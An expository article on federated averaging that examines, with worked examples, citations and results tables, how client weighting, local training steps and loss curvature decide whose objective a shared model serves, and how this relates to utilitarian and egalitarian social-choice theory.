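# Federated averaging with conflicting clients: utilitarian, egalitarian and intermediate rules for merging models

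## What is federated averaging, and when do clients' objectives conflict?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients. The clients may be millions of phones, a few dozen hospitals or a handful of companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy, or just the change, to a central server, which merges what it receives into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type is well suited to training a model that predicts the next word, but it also includes their passwords and private messages, so there is good reason to leave it on the phone.

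The same paper introduced federated averaging, or FedAvg, the standard method of merging. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, that clients can have distinct learning objectives, so a single model for everyone serves some of them worse than others. When these objectives differ, the merging rule determines how much each one counts. A model's principals are the people or groups whose aims it should serve. A client may represent one principal, as a phone does its owner, or many, as a hospital does its patients.

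### One round of federated averaging

Write x for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Client i holds n_i data points out of N in total, and its local loss f_i(x) is the average error on those points of a model with parameters x. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current x. Each of them then runs gradient descent: it computes the direction in which its own loss rises fastest and moves its copy x_i a small step the opposite way,

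x_i ← x_i − η ∇f_i(x_i),

where η sets the size of the step. In practice the client works through its data in small batches, once or several times over, and takes one step per batch. It sends the resulting x_i back. The server replaces the old model with a weighted average of the copies,

x ← p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + … + p_m x_m, with p_i = n_i/N,

and the next round begins.

To see what this procedure aims at, suppose that all clients take part and each takes exactly one step, using all its data. The average of the copies is then x − η(p_1 ∇f_1(x) + … + p_m ∇f_m(x)), which is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the sum

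F(x) = p_1 f_1(x) + … + p_m f_m(x).

F is the declared objective of federated averaging, and p_i is client i's stated weight in it. Weighting clients by data size makes F equal to the average error over all N data points, as if they were pooled. This choice of weights is also a judgement about how much each client's welfare counts.

To reduce communication, FedAvg has each client take many local steps between averages, where the one-step version takes only one. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at 1 MB per second or less and would join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, for a small number of rounds a day. Computation on the phone is a negligible burden by comparison, so extra local steps are worthwhile if they reduce the number of rounds. The reduction can be large. In a test on 10 million social-media posts, which McMahan and colleagues grouped by author into more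 than 500,000 clients, a next-word model reached 10.5% accuracy after 35 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 820 rounds of the one-step version. But the extra steps also cause client drift, the movement of each local model towards its own client's optimum, which can alter the objective that the procedure actually minimises.

### Three criteria for a shared model

A client is better off when its loss is lower, so one can read the negative of the loss, −f_i(x), as the client's utility. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, do this, and it turns the choice of a model into a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine the interests of many people into one decision. Three criteria from that theory recur throughout the literature:

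- The utilitarian rule chooses the model with the lowest weighted sum of client losses.
- The egalitarian or minimax rule chooses the model whose highest client loss is as low as possible.
- A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is better for one client without being worse for another.

Zhang and colleagues class FedAvg as utilitarian, because its objective F is a weighted sum of the clients' losses, and a later method, agnostic federated learning, as egalitarian. Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement than either rule. It excludes only models that could be improved for one client without making another worse off, so a range of models usually satisfies it, including some that perform very badly for one client.

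If one model were best for every client, it would satisfy all three criteria, and there would be no need to choose between them. Whether such a model exists depends on how the clients' data differ.

### Real and apparent conflict

Clients' data can differ in how often each input appears and in which output goes with a given input. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, sorts the differences between clients along these lines. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, and almost all photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or zoos. In such cases, clients see different inputs, or see some answers more often than others, but would agree on the right answer for any given picture. They may disagree about the answer itself when the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence or predict the next word in a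 message. *The Internet of Federated Things (IoFT)* (2021) gives the example that the word that should follow "I live in" differs from one phone's owner to the next.

Where clients agree on the right output for each input, their conflict is only apparent. A model that gives the agreed output everywhere has the lowest possible loss on every client's data at once, whatever mix of inputs each client has, and the weights p_i make no difference to that. Where clients want different outputs for the same input, the conflict is real, and a short calculation shows what a shared model does with it. Take an input that one client labels 1 and another labels 0, and let the model output a probability q that the label is 1. With weights p and 1 − p and the usual logarithmic loss, the weighted loss on this input is

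−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. The model reproduces the weights. At equal weights it outputs one half, a case that *Global Layers* (2023) describes as wrong for both clients, with gradient updates that tend to cancel. At p = 0.9 the heavier client gets nearly what it wants and the lighter one gets close to the opposite. A larger network or a longer training run would not help, because the minimum itself lies there.

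A larger network can remove apparent conflict between clients, at least in theory, provided the model is flexible enough. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best slope for a client with data at the left end differs from the best slope for a client with data at the right end, even though both clients' data follow the same curve. Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, bound how far the local models stray from the shared one in each round, and prove that this bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. At infinite width, differences between clients have no effect, and FedAvg yields the same model as training on the pooled data for the same number of steps. The proof assumes that a certain matrix, which records how strongly training on one data point changes the output on another, has full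 rank. Two identical inputs produce identical rows in that matrix and break the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover clients that label the same input differently, and it gives no reason to expect a larger network to resolve a real conflict.

The two kinds are harder to tell apart when inputs are ambiguous. A blurred shape in the grass may be a kangaroo or a large dog, and the better guess depends on how common kangaroos are where the photograph was taken. An Australian client and a Norwegian one should want different outputs for the same blur, even though they would agree once they knew what the animal was. This disagreement fades as the pictures get clearer, whereas more detail in the input would not settle a disagreement about tone or taste.

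Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, tested both kinds of conflict on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To create real conflict, he divided the clients into two groups and randomly permuted the ten labels separately for each, so the same photograph of a ship might be class 3 in one group and class 7 in the other. FedAvg reached 40.8% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a separate model per group. Much of that gap was unavoidable. On any class where the two permutations differ, a single model can match only one group's label, so its accuracy on that class cannot exceed 50% when the groups are of equal size.

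Low accuracy does not prove that clients' objectives conflict, however. In another of Brännvall's tests, the clients' labels agreed, but each of ten groups held photographs of only one class, and FedAvg's accuracy fell to 17.2%. A good shared model was possible, since McMahan and colleagues had reached 86% on the same collection by training a small network on all the images together. A shared model can therefore serve its clients poorly because training failed or because the clients disagree, and better methods might fix the training but cannot remove the disagreement.

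Some real conflicts can be resolved by telling the model which client it is answering. Brännvall gave a single network 32 extra numbers that summarise the client's own data, and in the permuted-label test it reached 80.8%, slightly above the separate models. He trained it on pooled data, so the result shows what one network can represent but not whether federated rounds would find it. The extra numbers remove the contradiction by making the two groups' photographs different inputs. Similarly, a keyboard model given its owner's city can complete "I live in" correctly for everyone. Whether a conflict is real thus depends partly on what the model may see and on whether its answers may vary from client to client. Sometimes the answers must be the same for every client, or a single model is preferable for other reasons. *Advances and Open Problems* mentions clients that have no data of their own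 and the need to check a model by hand before release.

### What the standard benchmarks test

Most experiments on federated learning split one labelled dataset unevenly among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, introduced an adjustable version. They drew each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares, and then gave the client images in those proportions. A single number, α, controls how uneven the split is. When α is very large, every client has the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client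 holds only one class. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients this way, 500 to each.

A Dirichlet split changes which images each client gets but not their labels, so a photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" whichever client receives it. The clients in these benchmarks therefore only appear to conflict, apart from the effect of class frequencies on ambiguous images. In their most uneven settings, Hsu and colleagues raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9% by adding momentum on the server, which carries part of its earlier updates into each new one. This changed how the model trained but not the clients or their labels, so it could not have worked so well if the clients had required incompatible answers.

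Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated Dataset Simulation* that the Dirichlet split is still the prevailing method. They object that it reduces the many ways in which real clients differ to a single dimension, so conclusions drawn from it, including those about fairness, may not carry over to real deployments. In a review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) add that a split with fixed α often makes training look faster and smoother than it is in practice. Both groups want more realistic tests, but such tests do not necessarily introduce disagreement between clients. For example, one alternative that Siomos and colleagues propose gives each client images that a pretrained network represents similarly. This produces larger differences between clients than the Dirichlet split does, but every image keeps its one label, so clients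 do not disagree about how to label it.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer natural splits, which follow the real boundaries between writers, users or hospitals. These can contain real conflict. In the Shakespeare dataset of McMahan and colleagues, for example, each speaking role is a client, and two characters may well continue the same few letters differently. But a natural split mixes such disagreements with every other difference between clients, and an accuracy score does not separate them. Researchers who want to control real conflict usually create it themselves, as Brännvall did. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) illustrates the idea with an image that one client correctly labels "7" and another wrongly labels "1". FedAvg treats the wrong labels the same way as a sincere difference of opinion, because the server receives only parameters, but the distinction matters to anyone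 deciding whose objective should count.

Results from the standard benchmarks are therefore only indirect evidence about conflicts of value. A new method that raises the worst-off client's accuracy on a Dirichlet split may do so by training the model better, without making any other client worse off. When clients' objectives really conflict and the shared model is already Pareto optimal, any gain for one client means a loss for another.

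### A case with three clients

A case small enough to work by hand makes the rules easier to compare. Let the model be a single number x, say the strictness of a content filter that three organisations share. Clients A and B want x = 0 and client C wants x = 10. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between x and the value it wants:

f_A(x) = f_B(x) = ½x², and f_C(x) = ½(x − 10)².

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) use losses of this form to study FedAvg in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*. These losses are convenient because the gradient is x minus the client's preferred value, so every local step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to that value. A and B hold 450 data points each and C holds 100, so the stated weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. At x = 0 the losses of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 50; at x = 10 they are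 50, 50 and 0. The objectives conflict because the filter has one setting for all three organisations and no input that would let it distinguish between them.

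## In what sense does federated averaging maximise total welfare?

For the content filter, the declared objective of federated averaging is

F(x) = 0.45 · ½x² + 0.45 · ½x² + 0.10 · ½(x − 10)².

The slope of F is x − 1, so F is lowest at x = 1, where A and B each have a loss of 0.5 and C has a loss of 40.5. If a client's utility is the negative of its loss, this setting gives the highest weighted total utility. Federated averaging maximises welfare in this sense, and Zhang and colleagues trace the standard back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1780. But the unweighted total of the three losses is 41.5 at x = 1 and only 33.3 at x = 3.33. A server that weighted each organisation equally would therefore choose a different filter, and could also claim to maximise total welfare.

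### Counting data points or counting clients

With data-size weights, F is the average error over the pooled data, so every data point counts equally and a client's weight is proportional to the number of data points it holds. If the server instead sets p_i = 1/m, where m is the number of clients, every client counts equally, however much data it holds. Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning*, describe p_i as the importance the server gives to client i. They note that any set of weights is possible, but that in practice the server uses one of these two.

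The filter setting that maximises weighted welfare is the weighted average of the clients' preferred values, x = 10p_C. Weighting by data gives x = 1, and weighting clients equally gives x = 3.33. As C's weight p_C goes from 0 to 1, x goes from 0 to 10, so every setting in that range is the utilitarian choice under some weights. Each is also Pareto optimal, because any move within the range either helps C and hurts A and B, or does the reverse. So until the weights are fixed, maximising a weighted sum rules out only settings below 0 or above 10.

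The two sets of weights also respond differently to how the clients are organised. Suppose A and B merge their IT departments and register as a single client. The new client holds 900 data points, and its loss is the average of theirs, which is still ½x².

| Weights | Registered clients | Setting x | Loss of A and of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By data size | A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
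| By data size | A+B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Equal per client | A, B, C | 3.33 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Equal per client | A+B, C | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Under equal weights, the merger leaves A and B with one vote instead of two, and the filter moves from 3.33 to 5, although nobody's data or wishes have changed. C could gain by registering eight regional offices as separate clients. It would then hold eight of ten votes, and the filter would move to 8. Neither change would affect the filter if clients were weighted by data size, because regrouping the data points leaves their total error unchanged.

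So equal weights need a further rule about what counts as one client. That is easy to decide when each client is a phone with one owner, but hard when the clients are companies that can merge or set up subsidiaries. With data-size weights, a client can increase its weight by adding data. If C included each of its 100 data points nine times, it would have a weight of 900, equal to that of A and B together, and the filter would move to 5. The server might not detect this, since it never sees the data.

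### Why add utilities at all?

The best-known argument for summing utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem in 1955 about how a society should rank lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. The theorem's first condition is that the preferences of every individual, and those of society or an observer ranking on its behalf, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The central axiom, Independence, requires that if one lottery is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both does not change which is better. Anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility, on some scale of utility. The second condition, a Pareto condition, connects the individuals' preferences to society's. In Harsanyi's original version, society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Karni and Weymark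 state the conclusion that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Take two people, Ann and Bob, and set each one's utility at 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Let W(a, b) be the social utility of an outcome that gives Ann a and Bob b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two lotteries, each of which depends on one toss of a fair coin:

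- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0);
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Both people are indifferent, so society must be too. Since society ranks lotteries by expected utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

When Bob gets 0 for certain, society must follow Ann's ranking, so W(a, 0) = w_A a for some constant w_A. The same reasoning gives W(0, b) = w_B b, and so W(a, b) = w_A a + w_B b. The argument works because the Pareto condition makes society indifferent to whether Ann and Bob win together or separately. If a and b are equal, Ann and Bob always end up level in the first lottery, so a rule that penalised the gap between them would favour that lottery.

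The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. A shared model does not allow this, because no setting of the filter gives A its loss at x = 0 and C its loss at x = 10. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory may consider cases that are merely possible. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) also gives a proof that does not need Harsanyi's unstated assumptions. If outcomes cannot be combined freely, the weights may no longer be unique. In the filter example, A and B have the same loss at every setting, so weights of 0.45 and 0.45 give the same ranking of settings as weights of 0.9 and 0.

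### From the theorem to federated averaging

Harsanyi's theorem supports some weighted sum of utilities. Getting from there to the sum that federated averaging minimises would take two further steps, and both are open to dispute.

One assumption is that a client's utility is −f_i. The utilities in the theorem describe attitudes to risk, so if −f_C is C's utility, C must be indifferent between a certain loss of 25 and an even chance of a loss of 0 or 50. A hospital that could tolerate a mediocre diagnostic model but not a terrible one would prefer the certain 25. Its utility would then fall faster and faster as its loss grew, and the theorem would support a sum of transformed losses, not F. Zhang and colleagues regard the training loss as a stand-in for accuracy on test data, which they write would ideally be a client's utility but is hard to optimise directly.

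The economist Amartya Sen raised the general form of this problem against Harsanyi, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede it. They illustrate it by supposing that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.5, but if one has all ten units and the other has none, the total is 3.2. A sum of utilities can therefore favour the worse off, so the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism in Bentham's sense. It does establish that, if everyone's well-being counts alike, a society that is neutral about risks to one person's well-being must be neutral about inequality between people, and a society that is averse to such risks must be averse to inequality.

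The other step is to choose the weights. In the proof above, w_A is the social utility of giving Ann her best outcome and Bob his worst. It therefore depends on how society already ranks that outcome and cannot be used to justify the ranking. The original Pareto condition also permits negative weights. Ensuring that they are positive requires a stronger version, under which society prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. Sen objected to this looseness as well. Mongin (1994) reports that he wanted an axiomatisation in which the individual utilities are defined independently and the weights have an invariance property. The weights in federated averaging do not vary with the clients' losses, since n_i/N depends only on the amount of data. But whoever designed the system chose those weights, and Harsanyi's theorem does not justify that choice.

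Equal weights require a further principle of impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. It assumes that we can compare levels of well-being between people. For clients, this means comparing losses, which is itself difficult. Harsanyi also had a separate argument, in which an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone ranks the outcomes, and therefore cares about average utility.

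The second argument helps show what federated averaging assumes. F with data-size weights is the expected loss of an observer who has an equal chance of being any data point. An observer with an equal chance of being any client would minimise the average with weights 1/m. Neither quite matches Harsanyi's observer, who takes the place of a person, so data points and clients matter to this argument only as a way of counting people. If A and B each served 500 people and C served 1,000, an observer who might be any of those people would give C half the weight and choose x = 5.

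### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised another objection to the theorem. Suppose that society has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims. In Segal's numerical version, from *Randomization and Fairness*, giving the good to person 1 produces utilities of 1 and 0, and giving it to person 2 produces 0 and 1. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of ½. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the coin toss was obviously better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

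*Fairness and risk attitudes* describes the same case by states of the world. The fair policy gives the good to person 1 in the first state and to person 2 in the second, while the unfair policy gives it to person 1 in both. The policies differ only in the second state, where society is indifferent about which of the two gets the good. Someone who still prefers the fair policy must hold that what happens in one state affects the value of what happens in the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore classify the objection as a denial of Independence.

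Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axioms of rational choice apply to social decisions as well as individual ones. He argued that anyone who finds the sum too indifferent to equality should keep these axioms and give up the individualist premise that social welfare depends only on individual preferences. He thought giving up that premise would be a mistake, since it would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. Another way to defend the sum is to count unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it, so that the two policies no longer have the same outcomes in the second state. *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds some truth in this defence but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction.

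The disagreement is about whether a fair chance is worth something to a person who ends up with nothing. For a shared model, this matters most when no compromise is possible, for example when the filter must either block or allow a certain kind of post. When a compromise is possible, tossing a coin may be worse for everyone. If one client's loss is lowest at x = 0 and another's at x = 10, with the squared losses used above, a coin toss between the two gives each client an expected loss of 25, whereas x = 5 gives each a certain loss of 12.5. Minimising the equally weighted sum of losses gives x = 5 without any appeal to fairness.

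### The case for data-size weights

Since neither the theorem nor the objection settles the weights, the case for data size has to rest on other grounds. Devkota, Thrasher and colleagues (2026), in *FedVG*, describe the usual one: when clients' data are alike, a larger dataset typically yields a more reliable local model. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all three organisations want the same setting but each can only estimate it, from data points with random noise of variance σ². Client i's estimate then has variance σ²/n_i, and the weighted average has variance

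σ²(p_1²/n_1 + … + p_m²/n_m).

The variance of the merged estimate is lowest, at σ²/N, when each client's weight p_i equals its share of the data, n_i/N. For three clients with 450, 450 and 100 data points, the variance is 0.0010σ² under data-size weights and 0.0016σ² under equal weights. Weighting the clients equally increases the variance as much as discarding about 377 of the 1,000 data points would.

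This is a good argument when the conflict between clients is only apparent. In the filter example the conflict is real, because C wants 10 and the others want 0. C would still want 10 if it had ten times as much data, or a tenth as much. The amount of data determines how precisely the server can estimate what C wants, which is a poor basis for deciding how much C's wishes should count. Very small clients pose a practical problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the loss on a few samples may be a bad guide to a client's true loss. That justifies treating the estimate with caution, but it doesn't justify giving the client's interests less weight.

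Devkota and colleagues reject weighting by data size when clients differ. They give more weight to a client whose model has a small gradient on a shared validation set, meaning the model would need little adjustment to do well there. This is sensible if the validation set has the right answers, but in a real conflict, whoever assembled the set would decide the outcome. If the set reflected the wishes of A and B, a local model at x = 0 would have a gradient of zero and C's model at x = 10 would have a gradient of 10, so C would get almost no weight.

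A better argument for using data-size weights as welfare weights is that large clients may represent more people. If every patient contributes one record, a hospital with 900 records has nine times as many patients as one with 100, and weighting by records gives every patient equal influence. Weighting the hospitals equally would give each patient of the small hospital nine times the influence of a patient of the large one. But the argument depends on people contributing similar amounts of data, which they don't do on phones. Someone who types ten times as much as a neighbour gets ten times the influence on how the keyboard behaves.

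### Whose data reach the server

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question whether training should target the mixture of clients' data that happens to be available. In their example, a server has access to many expensive phones but only a few of other kinds. Software engineers and other technical people are 70% of the users of the expensive phones but 5% of the users of the other kinds, which make up most of the world's phones. If, for illustration, expensive phones supplied 90% of the training data but were 10% of the phones in use, and all users of a given kind of phone contributed equally, technical users would supply 63.5% of the data but be 11.5% of the people the model serves.

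Even among identical phones, the amounts of data can be misleading. A phone's chance of taking part depends on whether it is charging and connected to the internet, and Mohri and colleagues note that the same uncertainties can affect how large a sample the server gets from each client. Someone with an old battery or an unreliable connection may therefore count for less, though nobody decided that they should. Participation can also shift the effective weights away from the stated ones, so the final weighting is even harder to infer from n_i/N.

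A utilitarian can accept all of this. The phone example is an objection to using shares of the training data as weights when they differ from shares of the population, and the natural remedy is to reweight the sum to match the population. Mohri and colleagues go further and protect against the worst mixture, because they assume that the right one is unknown. If the operator knows who will use the model, that assumption fails, and the example alone gives little reason to abandon the sum.

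### Giving every client the same weight

The simplest alternative is to ignore data size. Michieli and Ozay, in *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?*, compared FedAvg with FairAvg, which differs only in that the server takes a plain average of the models it receives in each round. They used five datasets, split among between 30 and 1,000 clients, with a few clients holding a large share of the data. Two, five or ten clients reported in each round. The final accuracy of the shared model, in per cent, was as follows, with FedAvg first and FairAvg second in each cell:

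| Dataset | 2 clients per round | 5 clients per round | 10 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 75.9 / 76.4 | 70.4 / 78.7 | 70.6 / 78.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 85.1 / 86.5 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 92.6 / 92.8 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 66.2 / 70.9 | 77.0 / 77.6 | 82.3 / 81.5 |
| Sent140 (sentiment of tweets) | 63.3 / 63.6 | 67.2 / 67.5 | 69.5 / 69.3 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 36.1 / 36.1 | 41.1 / 40.5 | 42.4 / 42.1 |

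FairAvg was ahead in ten of the fifteen comparisons, behind in four and level in one. But most of the differences were small, and with ten clients per round it was slightly behind on three of the five datasets. The large gains, of about eight points, were on the synthetic data, where 30 clients held an average of 320 samples each with a standard deviation of 1,052. A handful of clients therefore had most of the data, and no client had more than four of the ten classes. Michieli and Ozay attribute the pattern to these large clients pulling the shared model towards the few classes they hold. They found no such benefit on Shakespeare, where a client may have as many as 61 of the 80 characters.

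These results are better evidence about training than about welfare. On the synthetic data, a model trained on all the data in one place reached 78.5% accuracy. FairAvg with ten clients per round matched it, while FedAvg fell eight points short. Yet training on pooled data has the same objective as weighting clients by data size. If equal weights bring the model closer to the pooled result, they have probably corrected a fault in the training, such as large swings from round to round. Michieli and Ozay did find that FairAvg's accuracy generally fluctuated less. They report the shared model's accuracy overall, not for each client, so the comparison cannot show whether the small clients gained or whether any client lost.

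## How does the training procedure change whose objective counts?

The stated weights p_i determine whose objective counts only if training minimises the declared sum F. Federated averaging does so when every client takes one step per round. With many steps per round, the model often converges to the minimum of a different sum, where client i's loss has an effective weight w_i different from p_i. The difference can depend on the speed of a client's processor or the quality of its connection, which nobody chose as a basis for distributing influence.

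### Client drift

After its first local step, each client computes the next gradient at its own copy of the model, without input from the others, so further steps bring the copy closer to that client's optimum. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) point out that the server's average therefore moves towards the average of the clients' optima, which is generally not the optimum of F. They prove that this client drift persists even when every client takes part and uses all its data at every step, so it does not come from noise.

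In the content-filter example, drift alone does not change where the filter settles. Each step covers a fraction η of the remaining distance to the client's preferred value, so t steps cover 1 − (1 − η)^t of it. With η = 0.1 and ten steps, that is 65%. If a round starts at x = 1, the copies of A and B each move down by 0.65 and C's copy moves up by 5.86. After multiplying by the stated weights, A and B together contribute −0.586 and C contributes +0.586, so the movements cancel. The filter still settles at 1, and it gets there in fewer rounds than with one step per round. The cancellation depends on all three clients taking the same number of steps and having losses with the same curvature.

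### When some clients take more steps

If the steps are small, t_i steps move client i's copy about t_i times as far as one step would. The server multiplies that movement by p_i, so a round is approximately a step of gradient descent on a sum with weights

w_i = p_i t_i / (p_1 t_1 + … + p_m t_m).

For the irregular losses of neural networks, too, Wang and colleagues prove that FedAvg with small enough steps converges to a point where the gradient of the reweighted sum is zero.

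Step counts usually differ. McMahan and colleagues had each client make a fixed number of passes over its own data, so its step count t_i is proportional to its data size n_i. Since p_i is also proportional to n_i, w_i is proportional to n_i squared. *FEDSHUFFLE* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) derives the same squared weights for clients that each hold many copies of a single data point. In the filter example, C's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.024, which moves the filter from x = 1 to x = 0.24 and raises C's loss from 40.5 to 47.6.

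Squaring also undoes a property that made data-size weights attractive, namely that regrouping the data leaves the result unchanged. For one pass per round and small steps, the filter settles as follows:

| Arrangement | Minimum of the declared F | Setting after training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C train separately | 1 | 0.24 |
| A and B register as one client | 1 | 0.12 |
| C registers ten offices with 10 data points each | 1 | 0.02 |
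| C includes each of its data points nine times | 5 | 6.67 |

A group now gains influence by merging its clients and loses influence by splitting them, which is the reverse of what happens when each client has an equal vote. Copying data increases a group's influence even more than the declared weights suggest.

The squared weights may also explain part of FairAvg's success. If clients make a fixed number of passes, FairAvg's plain average of their models gives them effective weights proportional to t_i, and therefore to n_i, which are the weights that FedAvg declares. In the filter example, the plain average would settle at x = 1, whereas equal treatment of the clients requires 3.33. If the clients in Michieli and Ozay's experiment made a fixed number of passes, these effective weights would help explain why FairAvg matched training on pooled data while FedAvg fell short. To make every client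 count equally, a server would have to give each model a weight inversely proportional to n_i.

Hardware has a similar effect, because faster computers complete more steps when each round lasts a fixed time. If A and B complete twenty steps while C completes ten, the filter settles at 0.53.

These figures are for very small steps. With batches of 10 data points, one pass is 45 steps for A and B and 10 for C. The filter settles at 0.28 when η = 0.01 but at 0.68 when η = 0.1, because with the larger step size A and B reach their optimum early in the round and their remaining steps hardly move them. Reducing the step size therefore makes this distortion worse.

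### How large the error is, and what FedNova does about it

Wang and colleagues also bound the damage to the declared objective. The squared length of F's gradient would be zero at a minimum of F. Under unequal step counts, they can guarantee only that it falls to 2χ²κ², where

χ² = (p_1 − w_1)²/w_1 + … + (p_m − w_m)²/w_m

is the chi-square distance between stated and effective weights, and κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ. More rounds of training do not remove this term. Because of the division by w_i, χ² is large when training nearly ignores a client that has a substantial stated weight. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, derive a limit without the factor of 2, and the filter example meets it exactly. There χ² is 0.245 and the gradients' variance under the effective weights is 2.35. Their product, 0.576, equals the squared slope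 of F at x = 0.24.

The error is zero if the two sets of weights coincide or the clients' losses are identical. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, identify another harmless case, in which one model minimises every client's loss and so no client moves away from it, however many steps it takes. They consider this case unrealistic and add that sharing data would then have little point, which is too strong a claim because clients who agree on every label may still have too little data to learn the task alone. The effective weights determine the final result when the conflict is real, but may affect the speed of training more than the result when the conflict is only apparent and the network is flexible enough.

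To restore the stated weights, Wang and colleagues propose FedNova. The server divides each client's total movement by its number of steps, averages the results with weights p_i, and multiplies the average by a common number of steps so that rounds remain productive. They tested it on CIFAR-10, split unevenly among 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round for two passes. Horvath and colleagues later compared it with FedAvg and with their own method, FedShuffle, on Shakespeare and on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

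| Experiment | FedAvg | FedNova | FedShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain local steps | 60.68 | 66.31 | – |
| CIFAR-10, local momentum | 65.26 | 73.32 | – |
| CIFAR-10, two to five passes at random | 64.22 | 73.22 | – |
| Shakespeare | 48.61 | 43.29 | 59.57 |
| Shakespeare, momentum | 64.64 | 61.65 | 67.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.29 | 50.63 | 51.07 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are substantial, but every photograph in that dataset has one label, so they show that the distortion harms training but not which clients it favours. On Shakespeare, FedNova was less accurate than FedAvg even though its weights were closer to the declared ones. Horvath and colleagues object that FedNova scales down the contribution of whichever client has made the most progress. FedShuffle instead divides each client's step size by that client's number of data points, so that one pass over the data moves every client's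 model a comparable distance.

Requiring every client to take the same number of steps would also equalise the weights, but minimising the right objective does not guarantee a better model after a limited number of rounds. Horvath and colleagues tried two versions of this on Shakespeare, and without momentum neither exceeded 37%. In one version, every client took only as many steps as the client with the least data, so most clients left much of their data unused.

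### When some clients care more than others

Equal step counts do not remove the distortion if the clients' losses have different curvatures. Let client i's loss be

f_i(x) = ½a_i(x − e_i)²,

where e_i is its optimum and a_i is the curvature, which determines how quickly its loss grows as x moves away from e_i. If losses measure welfare, a_i expresses how strongly the client cares. Each local step multiplies the remaining distance to e_i by 1 − ηa_i, so after t steps the copy has covered a share

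s_i = 1 − (1 − ηa_i)^t

of that distance. The shared model comes to rest where the weighted movements cancel:

p_1 s_1(x − e_1) + … + p_m s_m(x − e_m) = 0.

When t = 1, s_i = ηa_i and the equation is the condition for a minimum of F. If the steps are small enough for local training to converge, s_i approaches 1 for every client as t grows, so the curvatures drop out of the equation.

Take two clients with equal stated weights. A tolerant client has curvature 1 and wants x = 0, and a sensitive client has curvature 9 and wants x = 10. With η = 0.1:

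| Local steps | Share covered, tolerant | Share covered, sensitive | Final x | Loss, tolerant | Loss, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 7.1 | 25.2 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 70.0 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 112.5 |

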